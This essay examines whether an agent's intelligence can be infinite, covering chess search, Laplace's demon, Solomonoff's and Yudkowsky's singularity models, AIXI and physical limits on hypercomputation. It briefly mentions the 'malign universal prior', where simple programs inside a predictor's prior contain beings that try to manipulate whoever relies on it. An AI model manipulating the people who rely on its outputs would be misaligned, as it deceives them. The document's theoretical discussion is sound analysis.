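# Finite and Infinite Intelligence: Physical Limits on What an Agent Can Do, and What They Tell a Forecaster

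## What it means to call an agent's intelligence finite or infinite

Writers on the future of artificial intelligence sometimes describe a coming machine as "unimaginably intelligent". Readers who take this to mean "infinitely intelligent" may assume that the machine could do anything, including predict today whether rain will fall on Paris a year from now, win a lost game of chess against an opponent who makes no mistakes, or develop a cure for ageing within a week. If the phrase means only "far more intelligent than any human", whether the machine could do each of these things is an open question, and answering it takes some knowledge of weather, chess and biology.

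The difference matters most to forecasters, because a forecast works by ruling outcomes out. If an agent has no bounds, any outcome is consistent with its existence unless the forecaster also knows exactly what it wants. If it has bounds, even enormous ones, the forecaster can rule some outcomes out. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, take "superintelligence" to mean arbitrarily high cognitive ability within the laws of physics. They note that nothing less intelligent can do what such an agent cannot. A limit that holds for it therefore holds for every machine anyone might build, so the forecaster can apply it without guessing about the technology.

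### Agents, intelligence and computation

An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. People, companies and chess programs are all agents. Much of the literature on intelligence starts from *Universal Intelligence*, by the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), which condenses a long list of psychologists' definitions into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is any situation that responds to the agent's actions with observations and some signal of success. One of their examples is a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player guesses, before they settle, whether none, one or two will show heads. A right guess wins the coins. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices after a few rounds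 and changes the guess. Intelligence in this sense means doing well at that game, at chess, at finding food and at problems the agent has never met before.

Intelligence is a property of an agent's choices, so luck does not count. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player wins the note by answering "Yes" and loses it by answering "No", until the thirteenth round, when the questioner shoots anyone who answers "Yes". By then "Yes" is the intelligent answer, but a less intelligent player who has missed the pattern may survive by saying "No". Resources do not count either, so a bigger army does not make a general more intelligent. Resources and intelligence are slightly harder to separate in computers, because more computing power often makes the same program choose better.

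*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses Legg and Hutter's definition alongside Pei Wang's, which describes intelligence as an agent's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Under Wang's definition, infinite intelligence is close to a contradiction, because an agent with unlimited resources has no shortage to cope with. Legg and Hutter also turned their informal definition into a formula that adds up an agent's success over all environments a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the informal definition but rejects that weighting. The informal definition is enough for most purposes.

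A superintelligence is an agent, or an organised group of agents, far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Authors differ on how much better it must be. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets the threshold at a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts' work amounts to a few hundred thousand person-years, which is large but finite.

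Computation means following fixed rules, step by step, to turn some symbols into others. A bit is the amount of information needed to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real-valued numbers, such as a multiplication, and is the usual unit for counting computation. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a machine that performs 10^18 FLOP per second is three orders of magnitude faster than one that performs 10^15.

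### Three things "infinite" can mean

"Infinite" sometimes describes growth. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software, rises about tenfold a year. Hardware improves by a factor of 1.5 for the same money, spending on it grows by 2.5, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient; the product is a little over 11, which they round down. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by a factor of ten billion, which is still finite, and steady exponential growth stays finite however long it runs. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises as the quantity grows. Suppose the ability of machines doubles in a year, then in six months, then in three, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit within two years, so ability would pass every finite level before that date. Mathematicians call such a date a singularity,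 though many people now use the word for any very fast take-off in AI, including those that stay finite. Genewein and colleagues add that in natural finite systems, frictions typically bend the curve into an S long before that date.

A different idea is unbounded computation, which is ordinary step-by-step computation with no limit on the number of steps or the amount of memory. At any moment, a machine of this kind has taken finitely many steps and used a finite amount of memory, but it can take 10^500 steps if a problem needs them.

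A hypercomputer could compute things that no ordinary computer could, even with unlimited time and memory. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop. An unbounded computer can run the program and confirm that it stops if it does, but if the program never stops, the computer runs forever without giving an answer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no other algorithm works for every program either. A hypercomputer could give the correct answer in every case. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, also cannot be run exactly on an ordinary computer of any size. The computer scientists Cockshott, Mackenzie and Michaelson judge existing proposals for building a hypercomputer "almost certainly infeasible".

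These ideas can overlap. If a computer completed infinitely many steps of a program in a finite time, anyone could then check whether the program had stopped, and that would be hypercomputation. In most arguments, though, the ideas are separate. Someone who expects very fast progress is not thereby predicting that a machine will solve the halting problem, and a theorist who assumes unlimited steps to simplify a proof is not making a forecast.

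### Finite but very large: chess

A finite computation can still be infeasible, and chess is the standard illustration. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes a way to play perfectly without any insight. The player lists every legal move, every reply to each, and so on until every possible game has ended. Each game must end, because the rules allow a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The player then marks each ending as a win, a loss or a draw and works backwards to label the earlier positions. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, and drawn otherwise. Chess is solved once the opening position has been labelled.

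No computer that anyone could build would be able to search every line of play in chess, though an unbounded computer could do it without hypercomputation. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 10^3 possibilities and a 40-move game gives 10^120. He wrote that a machine checking one line per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, though his own figures give about 10^106 years. On one classic estimate, a computer with the mass of the Earth, running at the highest speed quantum mechanics permits for as long as the Earth has existed, would process about 10^93 bits. That is less than one bit per line, by a factor of 10^27.

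That verdict applies to one method, not to the task itself. The 10^120 lines repeat the same positions many times. Shannon saw that a "dictionary" with the right move for each position would do just as well, and he estimated that there are roughly 10^43 positions. A later paper by the computer scientist Tromp, *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10^44*, bases its estimate on a random sample of two million positions, each checked for legality. By either estimate, the dictionary is some 75 orders of magnitude shorter than the list of lines.

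Solving chess is still far out of reach. The free chess website Lichess reports in *Op1* that complete tables exist for positions with up to seven pieces on the board. There are about 4.2 × 10^14 positions with seven pieces and 3.8 × 10^16 with eight. The site has put tables online for 1.3% of the eight-piece positions, and these fill 63 tebibytes, a little over one bit per position. Full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon", and a game of chess starts with thirty-two pieces. This obstacle is an engineering limit, which holds for one kind of technology but could be overcome by another. A physical limit follows from the laws of nature and holds for any technology. Strong play doesn't require solving the game. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 after examining a tiny fraction of the possible lines of play.

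### Laplace's imagined intelligence

The classic description of a mind without limits comes from the French mathematician Laplace. In *Essay on probabilities* (1814), he imagined an intelligence that knew, at one instant, all the forces of nature and the situation of everything in it, and was vast enough to analyze all this data. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past. Laplace's confidence came from astronomy. Alexis Clairaut had calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb Halley's comet and when in 1759 it would pass closest to the sun, and he had seen it return. Laplace held that a single molecule of air follows a path as regular as a planet's, and that the two look different only because of human ignorance. He thought human minds could keep approaching the intelligence he imagined but would always remain "infinitely removed"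 from it.

Laplace's picture combines complete data with unlimited power to analyse it, and only the power of analysis is intelligence. If the data are slightly wrong, even a perfect analysis begins with the wrong initial conditions. How much that matters depends on chaos, behaviour in which small uncertainties grow exponentially with time. Laplace's essay describes an intelligence that knows everything that will happen, but doesn't describe it changing any of it. Even so, Heninger and Johnson see in Laplace one real reason to think a superintelligence would be practically unbounded. If the world is as predictable as he supposed, a clever enough agent could exploit that regularity to excel at anything.

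### Four claims about a maximum

People who say that intelligence "has limits" may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is often only weak support for the others.

The most abstract meaning of "finite intelligence" is that intelligence itself has a maximum. Whether it does depends on how intelligence is measured. Legg and Hutter's formal score has a maximum by construction. No environment gives a total reward above 1, and the weights on the environments add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1. If the measure is instead the largest board on which an agent can play perfect chess, there is no maximum. Even a scale that stops at 1 is less reassuring than it looks, because two agents with nearly the same score can differ greatly in what they can do.

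The claim that a physical agent's intelligence has a maximum is empirical. If an agent has a finite share of matter and energy, cannot send signals faster than light, and must give off some heat whenever it erases information (Landauer's limit), then its intelligence has a maximum even when measured on a scale with no upper limit.

A finite maximum need not be near the human level, though a sceptic could easily assume that it is. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, but other designs need not share those constraints. Heninger and Johnson find it "a bit suspicious" to assume that humans are close to the maximum. Genewein and colleagues think a plateau at or near human intelligence is unlikely, at least for groups of AI systems, because people can copy such systems exactly, memories included, run them faster, and let them pool what they learn. Among the results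 of existing systems, they list a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem about the limits of quantum speed-ups. That result is hard to reconcile with a maximum just above ordinary human ability.

Another claim is that the maximum limits what the agent can bring about. Here the task matters at least as much as the agent. Heninger and Johnson define a task's ceiling as the best performance any agent could reach, and its headroom as the gap between that ceiling and what humans already manage. Tic-tac-toe has almost no headroom because people play it nearly perfectly. Long-range weather forecasting may also have little, because its ceiling may be low. After about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess from historical averages, and Heninger and Johnson argue that no amount of intelligence could make forecasts reliable very far ahead.

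Chess also has a limit beyond which more intelligence doesn't help. Shannon imagined a game between two players of unlimited intellect. They draw colours and survey the pieces for a moment, then either one of them resigns or they agree to a draw. Neither could do better by being more intelligent, and even an infinite mind would lose from a lost position against a faultless opponent.

An agent whose thinking has no limits can therefore still fail at a task. It is also possible for an agent's thinking to have a limit that doesn't affect the task. If finding a cure for ageing takes a millionth of the computation that physics allows, the physical maximum doesn't affect whether a superintelligence finds one, and the years needed to test a treatment in living people may matter far more. Genewein and colleagues include delays of this kind in their list of fundamental limits, along with the speed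 of light and the halting problem. They also warn that it is hard to tell from the list whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a full human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate.

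## Infinite intelligence as a forecast and as a mathematical ideal

Some writers have extrapolated the growth of computing to a definite date at which their equations give an infinite quantity. Others assume unlimited computation, either to define a perfect agent or to find out which problems would still be hard. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff contributed to both lines of work. Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026) dates his invention of algorithmic probability to 1960. Hutter later built the idea into AIXI. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff published a forecast in which the community of computer scientists, most of them artificial, becomes infinite.

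### The speed explosion

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) asked what happens once machines do the research that makes computers cheaper. He estimated that the cost of computing halved every four years, and he assumed that the pace is proportional to the number of computer scientists, so twice as many would halve the cost in two years. In his model, machines as capable as human researchers count toward that number, and the same money buys more of them as computing gets cheaper.

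Let c be the size of the community, with the human one as 1, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers, in units such that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community each year at the starting price. Solomonoff's two equations are

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

where A = (ln 2)/4 reproduces the four-year halving when c = 1. Together they give

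dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

The square of c produces the infinity. In exponential growth, a quantity grows in proportion to its own size, dc/dt = k·c. Starting from 1, the solution is c = e^(kt), which is finite at every date. If the quantity grows in proportion to its own square, dc/dt = k·c², the solution is c = 1/(1 − kt), a hyperbola that passes every finite level before t = 1/k. This is called "hyperbolic growth". In Solomonoff's model, c becomes infinite after about four and a half years if R = 1, eleven years if R = 0.1 and twenty-one and a half if R = 0.01, so cutting the budget R a hundredfold delays the infinity by only seventeen years.

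Solomonoff also estimated when this would happen. In 1985 he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars, so ten thousand such machines would cost 100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to 100 million in forty years. Spending ten million a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" about eleven years later, around 2036. Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity, and wrote that such results in science usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations". Computing had become cheaper only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted taking future discoveries on faith. He instead expected growth by a factor of at least 100 in those eleven years.

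In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, later known for his writing on the dangers of AI, put the argument in terms of speed instead of numbers. Suppose that computing speed doubles for every two years of work by researchers. If the researchers are programs running on those computers, the relevant years are subjective ones, two years as the researchers experience them. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that six months. The total is

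2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years.

After n doublings the speed is 2^n and 4/2^n years remain, so the speed at each doubling is 4 divided by the years left. Under ordinary exponential growth, with a doubling every two calendar years, the machines would become only four times as fast over the same four years.

The last part of the series is the hardest to believe. The twentieth doubling, which makes the researchers about a million times faster than at the start, comes two minutes before the end. The next takes one minute, in which the researchers have to design a new chip and a factory has to make and install it. Faster computers speed up the researchers' thinking, but not necessarily the etching of silicon. If each generation needs at least one day in a factory, the speed can double at most once a day. Growth could still be very fast, but it would be at most exponential, so the speed would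 not become infinite in a finite time.

In his later essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asks how much progress would slow if Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998. He thinks anyone who expected it to fall to roughly the 1998 rate would be "way off base". When humans do the designing, then, the speed of their computers is only one of the things that set the pace, so the chip industry's record is weak evidence about what would happen if computers did all the thinking. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay predicted a singularity by 2021, but he has since marked it obsolete and no longer endorses the date or the argument from hardware trends.

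### Adding intelligence to speed

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes a speed explosion, in which machines keep getting faster, from an intelligence explosion, in which they keep getting more intelligent. Either could happen without the other. The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, arguing that a machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one still, and so on. Chalmers then combines the two explosions. If every generation needs two subjective years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, infinitely many generations fit into four calendar years, and both speed and intelligence pass every finite level in that time.

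Chalmers immediately adds that physics rules this out, either through relativity and quantum mechanics or, in a classical universe, because energy is finite. He still concludes that the same process might push speed and intelligence up to the limits of what is physically possible, and he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries on the article, he recalls coming across the idea of the combined explosion on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. He was fascinated by the thought that all of human history might converge to a single point, and he is "a little disappointed" that later discussions have dropped it.

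Even infinitely many generations of machines would not guarantee infinite intelligence. The AI researcher Drew McDermott, one of the commentators, pointed out that a series of ever smaller improvements can converge to a limit. If the first generation gains 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the machines level off about 21% above where they started. Chalmers replies that his argument defines each generation as exceeding the last by at least some fixed amount. This answers McDermott's logical point, but Chalmers grants that a critic may question whether real machines could keep making steps of that size.

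### Who would notice?

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, grants the speed explosion for the sake of argument and asks whether it would make anything more intelligent. He imagines a society of programs living in a simulated world. If all the extra computing power goes into running that world faster, the inhabitants' thoughts and surroundings speed up together, and they notice nothing unless they can see outside, where events appear to slow down. If computing power grows hyperbolically, their infinite future fits into a finite stretch of outside time, and the outside world appears to stop. Humans watching from outside could, for a while, record the simulation and replay it in slow motion. Eventually they would see something like noise, partly because perfectly compressed information looks random. A speed explosion could therefore happen without anyone, inside or outside, observing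 an intelligence explosion.

If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each thing it observes, which should improve its decisions. But Hutter suspects that there is a limit to how much anyone can do with a limited amount of information. If the surroundings speed up instead, the agent has more information for each decision and less time to digest it.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh argues that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists this among the objections to a singularity. Walsh is right about the dog, because it has no procedure for choosing chess moves that extra speed could accelerate. But the example doesn't generalise to every slow or weak player. A program that carries out Shannon's exhaustive search improves with speed, and with enough speed it plays perfectly. As Hutter puts it, more computing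 power leads to more intelligent decisions only if the algorithm "puts it to good use".

Hutter then asks whether intelligence has an upper bound. It would in a world containing only tic-tac-toe or chess, since both games have a perfect strategy. Suppose that a chess program's playing strength I climbs steadily towards the perfect score of 1 and reaches it at time 1. There is no explosion on this scale, but if strength is measured as 1/(1 − I), the same program's strength goes to infinity at time 1. Hutter thinks the original scale is more sensible, because a program at 0.999 is barely worse than a perfect one. The example still shows that it means little to say intelligence "goes to infinity" without fixing a scale. He leaves open whether the real world, which is far richer than chess, supports a scale with no upper bound.

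### Two seconds to organise infinity

In November 1998, Yudkowsky and the futurist Anders Sandberg argued on a mailing list about whether minds far above the human level would have to put up with badly designed old code, as companies do because rewriting everything costs too much. Yudkowsky expected such minds to redesign whatever mattered, using a vast excess of computing power. Sandberg asked where the excess would come from when so many other uses compete for it.

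Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, answered that he assumed a constantly growing pool, but conceded that even "aleph-null flops" might not give complete control. Aleph-null is the smallest infinity, the size of the set of counting numbers. He thought such a system could still organise only a finite portion of its power, so it would still face hard choices about what to optimise.

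The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) disagreed in a reply with the same title. He argued that with that much power, the system could keep raising its own clock speed. It could organise one millimetre of itself in the first second, the next millimetre in half a second, and so on, and within two seconds it would have "consolidated all of infinity". Bostrom added that the process might still seem very long to the system, unless it ran automatically, without conscious guidance.

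Yudkowsky and Bostrom were probably picturing different machines. Yudkowsky's reading fits an infinite row of ordinary computers, which performs infinitely many operations per second, but each computer is slow and organising the whole row takes forever. Bostrom needs a machine with no upper limit on its speed, which finishes infinitely many steps in two seconds and would be a hypercomputer. "Aleph-null flops" describes both machines, but only the first necessarily faces hard choices about organising itself.

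Either way, ordinary reasoning about plans fails for an infinite agent. A finite agent that uses 10^30 operations on one project has 10^30 fewer for the others, so it has to rank them. An agent with infinitely many operations has as many left as before. A forecaster can often predict what a finite agent will do by asking what its resources allow, but this doesn't work for an agent whose resources are infinite. Finite agents also don't approach the infinite case as they grow. For any finite amount of computation, there is some board so large that the agent can't play perfect chess on it. Adding computation raises the board size the agent can handle, but only unlimited computation removes the limit.

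A few weeks later Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: El Aleph*, argued that if there is infinite computing power at the end of the universe, there was equally infinite computing power at the Big Bang, so immensely powerful beings should have evolved there "by pure chance". This argument depends on the computing power being infinite. An event with any fixed probability above zero is practically certain to happen somewhere in infinitely many independent trials. But with 10^100 trials and a probability of one in 10^200 per trial, it almost certainly never happens. Assuming infinite computing power therefore lets a writer skip estimating the probability, which is necessary when the number of trials is finite.

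### AIXI, step by step

Infinity can still be useful for making definitions. The most developed example is AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. After each action, AIXI receives an observation and a numerical reward. It aims to maximize its total reward up to some horizon, without knowing at the start what sort of environment it is in.

AIXI begins with every environment that a computer could simulate. Each is a program that takes in actions and puts out observations and rewards. A program of L bits gets the weight 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler environments count for more. These weights are Solomonoff's prior, the probabilities AIXI assigns before seeing any evidence. After every turn, AIXI drops the programs whose output conflicts with what it has seen, and the rest keep their relative weights. For each available action, it then works out the best way to continue after every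 possible response and takes the weighted average of the total reward over the surviving programs. It chooses the action with the highest average.

Suppose a lamp has flashed red, green, red, green, red, green, and AIXI wins a coin if it guesses the next colour. A 20-bit program for "alternate forever" fits these flashes, and so does a 30-bit program for "alternate for six flashes, then stay green". The shorter program has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one. If these were the only candidates, guessing red would earn 1,024/1,025 of a coin on average, so AIXI would guess red. If the lamp then flashed green, AIXI would drop the shorter program and rely on the longer one. Because AIXI counts rewards up to the horizon, it would also give up a coin now to run a test if the result were likely to earn it more than a coin later. Genewein and colleagues point out that it therefore explores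 without a special instruction to do so, and stops when it has nothing useful left to learn.

No ordinary computer can carry out this recipe exactly, even with unlimited time and memory. Weighing the hypotheses requires knowing which programs will ever produce the observed history. Some will run forever without producing it, and by Turing's theorem no general procedure can identify them all. Exact AIXI would therefore need a hypercomputer. Programmers can approximate AIXI from below with programs that improve as they get more time, but Genewein and colleagues warn that for the brute-force versions, even linear gains require very rapidly growing amounts of computing.

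AIXI is a maximum in the narrow sense that no other agent earns a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights. Other agents may do better in a particular environment. For example, two equally simple worlds might differ only in which of two buttons, pressed on the first turn, gives reward forever and which ends all reward. No agent can do best in both. A program specialised for one benchmark may likewise beat AIXI on that benchmark. AIXI also lacks the complete data of Laplace's imagined intelligence. It starts out ignorant and has to learn, though on average no other agent learns from fewer observations. If two worlds look identical for a year whatever the agent does, neither AIXI nor any other agent can tell them apart during that year.

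The weights raise another objection, because they depend on program length, which varies with the programming language. Theorists often treat the choice of language as harmless in the long run, since a programmer can translate between two languages by adding an interpreter of fixed length. In the short run the choice can matter enormously, because an interpreter of 1,000 bits can change the weight of a hypothesis by a factor of 2^1000, or about 10^301. If the shortest programs in a language described worlds where any movement brings permanent misery, an AIXI that used this language might never move, and so would never find out that it was wrong. Which agent counts as "the most intelligent possible" therefore depends on the language, and nobody has found a neutral way to choose one. Leaving out worlds that seem irrelevant wouldn't be neutral either, because it builds in strong assumptions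 about which worlds matter.

AIXI is also not part of the world it models. All its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not, so none of them contains AIXI. It can't represent itself as a physical thing that its own actions might damage, or represent another AIXI as an opponent. This complicates Hutter's suggestion that competition would drive a society of ever more powerful programs towards a society of AIXIs, whose behaviour theorists could then study mathematically. In the original theory, the members of that society could not consider the correct hypothesis about the others. Genewein and colleagues report a 2025 extension, by Meulemans and others, that places the agent inside its environment and allows for other agents of the same kind. The extension repairs the definition, but the result is still an ideal and not a design.

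### The best program for a fixed budget

One can also define a maximum intelligence for a finite amount of computation. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel asks whether intelligence has an upper bound. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who then headed the Alignment Research Center, compares this to asking for an upper bound on strength. He says that if the amount of computation is fixed, there is a best way to use it. There are only finitely many sets of 10^40 operations, so one of them is best by any given standard. *Is (Artificial) Intelligence Unbounded?* reprints the exchange with light edits. The original transcript is machine-made and contains a transcription error in Patel's question, but the argument is still clear.

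The proof is short. Suppose that each of the 10^40 operations is chosen from a thousand options. There are then 1,000^(10^40) possible programs, and because that number is finite, at least one program has the highest score. To show how large the budget is, Hutter cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second. At that rate, eight billion brains would need 4 million to 40 million years to perform 10^40 operations.

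The proof shows that a best program exists, but not whether it is slightly better than the best one anybody has written or incomparably better. The proof also doesn't help anyone find that program, since checking the whole list would take far more than 10^40 operations. Christiano thinks there is probably no upper bound if computation and program length are both unlimited. He does expect there to be some optimal way to behave for an agent with a given goal and place in the universe, but no physical machine could work it out. Working it out would almost certainly involve simulating every universe the agent might be in.

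### Solving problems with unlimited computation

Theorists of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what their designers intend, often ask how they would solve a problem with unlimited computing power, an approach they call unbounded analysis. Chess again shows why this can help. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, and correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside. He also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in arithmetic follows from the one before, but that nothing in chess determines the next move. A faster machine would not have changed his mind, because he had no idea what procedure it should follow. Shannon's search supplied that procedure in 1950, although no one could run it to the end. Deep Blue's victory came 47 years later and required further ideas, such as a method for skipping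 lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move.

Any program that solves a problem on a real computer would also solve it on an unlimited one. So if nobody can describe a program that would work even with unlimited computing power, nobody has a practical solution either. If people also can't prove that no such program exists, they probably don't understand the problem yet. The second condition is needed because no ordinary program can solve the halting problem in any amount of time, and mathematicians understand exactly why.

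In *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, the alignment researcher johnswentworth (2020) uses the method to decide what to work on. A driver planning a trip across America doesn't start with petrol stations, because they are everywhere, but with an electric car, the charging points might shape the whole route. Computing power and data are becoming more plentiful, so he treats them like petrol stations and looks for the parts of alignment that would stay hard with unlimited amounts of both. The argument is stronger for computing power than for data, because a faster computer can't supply an observation that nobody has made.

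The obvious drawback is that nobody can run the program, so mistakes that a test would quickly expose can go unnoticed for years. A theorist can also assume the difficulty away. For example, an AI system that wants to build a more capable successor might need to know that the successor will share its goals. With unlimited computing power, it could check by simulating the successor exactly, but it would then have to be larger than the successor, and the problem was how to trust something more capable than itself. A theorist can also hide the difficulty in a symbol, for example by defining a function for "the ideal goodness of a move" in chess and building elaborate mathematics on it without ever saying how to calculate it.

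Unlimited computation can create difficulties too. In a comment on johnswentworth's post, John Maxwell raises the "malign universal prior", the worry that some of the simple programs in Solomonoff's prior contain intelligent beings who try to manipulate whoever relies on its predictions. Existing algorithms show no such failure, and it may be specific to one infinite method. johnswentworth agrees that the failure of a single method proves little. An agent with unlimited computing power need not use Solomonoff's method, and if avoiding it solves the problem, the problem was easy. He considers a problem a good candidate for being hard only if nobody knows how to solve it even with unlimited resources.

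Infinity therefore remains useful for showing what agents cannot do, since a task that is impossible for an agent with unlimited computation is impossible for every finite agent too. But if an unlimited agent could do something, a forecaster still has to work out how many operations the task takes before concluding anything about an agent with 10^40 operations. The speed explosion gives some reason to think that progress could outrun exponential growth for a while, if research speeds up with the computers that carry it out. It gives no reason to forecast infinite progress, because the growth would slow as soon as it depended on anything that doesn't speed up as well.

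## Whether known physics permits unlimited computation

In October 1997, members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped technology would free them from ageing and other biological limits, argued about where the growth of computing would stop. Ramez Naam (1997) started the discussion with *Constraints on the "singularity"*. He pointed out that a curve of computing power can rise to infinity on paper even though real machines face constraints that would flatten it. For example, Planck's constant seems to limit how finely anyone can build, and the speed of light limits how fast signals can cross a machine. He granted that future physics might remove these constraints, but asked where growth would level off under "the most stringent constraints we know of".

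Dan Clemmensen replied that some of this was "Not a problem for humans" and advised asking a superintelligence. Yudkowsky issued a "Continuing Challenge" under which anyone who wanted to set a physical limit on superintelligences first had to defend it against him. He answered "Infinite" to the question of how much computing power the universe could hold.

Sandberg objected that the challenge was useful only if the loopholes came from known physics or likely extensions of it. Otherwise Yudkowsky could always win by appealing to "the pink unicorn force". Yudkowsky then asked for one practical limit that is "mathematically unbreakable under the currently known laws of physics". Under these rules he could answer that general relativity permits time travel, and therefore infinitely fast computers, but not that general relativity might be wrong.

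Naam ended by saying he had always allowed that a future being might see past the limits. He wanted people to use what they knew, and was tired of hearing that "some smarter future being will figure /everything/ out". That claim is not a forecast, because it fits every outcome equally well. Sandberg added that if progress keeps accelerating, the curve will climb ever faster until it hits the limits set by physics, then suddenly flatten. On that view, a fast take-off makes physical limits more relevant to a forecast, because machines would reach them sooner.

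### The argument against limits

Yudkowsky argued that the burden of proof lies on whoever asserts a limit, because scientists have often been wrong about what is impossible, a superintelligence would know more than they do, and a supposed law fails if even one exception to it is possible.

Accepted physics has been wrong before. Etesi and Németi, in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, give the example of classical electrodynamics, which implies that an electron orbiting a nucleus must radiate. Quantum mechanics overturned that conclusion. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) notes more generally that no amount of evidence can prove a physical theory. But new physics can add limits as well as remove them. Relativity introduced a maximum speed and quantum mechanics introduced a limit on precision, neither of which existed in Newton's mechanics.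 There is some reason to expect that new physics would instead loosen the limits on computation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson observes in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* that most specific proposals for how quantum mechanics could be wrong would make computers more powerful. However, none of those proposals has experimental support.

A superintelligence would presumably know more physics than humans do, which would help it find any loopholes that exist but wouldn't create new ones. Physicists know far more about heat than they did in 1850, and a perpetual-motion machine looks no more feasible.

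Yudkowsky summarised the remaining premise as "One flaw, no law", and compared a law that has an exception to a secure computer system that has a backdoor. The comparison works only if all of known physics permits the exception, and if the exception is big enough to matter. A flaw that lets a machine store 1% more data than a supposed maximum disproves that maximum, but doesn't make storage infinite.

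It also helps to separate three kinds of impossibility:

- Some things are impossible in mathematics. Nobody will add two even numbers and get an odd one, and no ordinary program will solve the halting problem, whatever physicists discover.
- Some things are impossible under known physical law, such as a perpetual-motion machine. They could become possible if the law turned out to be wrong.
- Some things are possible in theory, but nobody knows how to do them. Flying a spaceship at 99.9999% of the speed of light is an example.

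Yudkowsky argued that limits on computing are all of the last kind. But Etesi and Németi distinguish what a device could compute under one chosen theory from what it could compute given everything known about the universe. General relativity alone may permit a machine that is still impossible under known law because quantum mechanics forbids it.

The burden of proof therefore depends on the claim. Nobody can prove that infinite computation is impossible under every physics that might turn out to be true. But Naam asked only what follows from known physics, so a derivation from it is enough to answer him. Someone who predicts that a machine will break a limit also has to give a reason.

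### Numbers with endless digits

Yudkowsky based his answer of "Infinite" partly on the claim that physical processes use real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. One such number could encode the solution to the halting problem. Its first binary digit would be 1 if the first program on a list eventually stops and 0 if it doesn't, the second digit would do the same for the second program, and so on. A machine that stored this number exactly and could read any digit would be a hypercomputer.

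No known object can store such a number. Suppose someone tries to encode it in the length of a metre-long rod. The 33rd binary digit corresponds to about the width of an atom, and heat keeps the atoms moving. The 116th corresponds to less than the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10^-35 metres. Aaronson explains that an object squeezed into so small a space would collapse into a black hole, so most physicists consider shorter lengths meaningless. Unlimited precision would also violate the Bekenstein bound on information. Yudkowsky suggested using chaos to magnify tiny differences until they become visible, but chaos also magnifies noise. And in standard quantum mechanics, a particle has no exact position with endless digits to magnify.

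*Martin Davis* (2025), an overview of the logician's work, describes a more general criticism he made. The philosopher Jack Copeland and the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann had proposed "physically realizable" machines that compute more than an ordinary computer can. Davis replied that these machines succeed only by violating the finiteness conditions in Turing's analysis of computation. For instance, a network whose connection strengths are exact real numbers can give uncomputable answers if somebody first puts an uncomputable number into it. Davis didn't think anyone could completely rule out a physical process that produces uncomputable numbers, but it would be hard to recognise one, since an ordinary program can reproduce any finite list of outputs.

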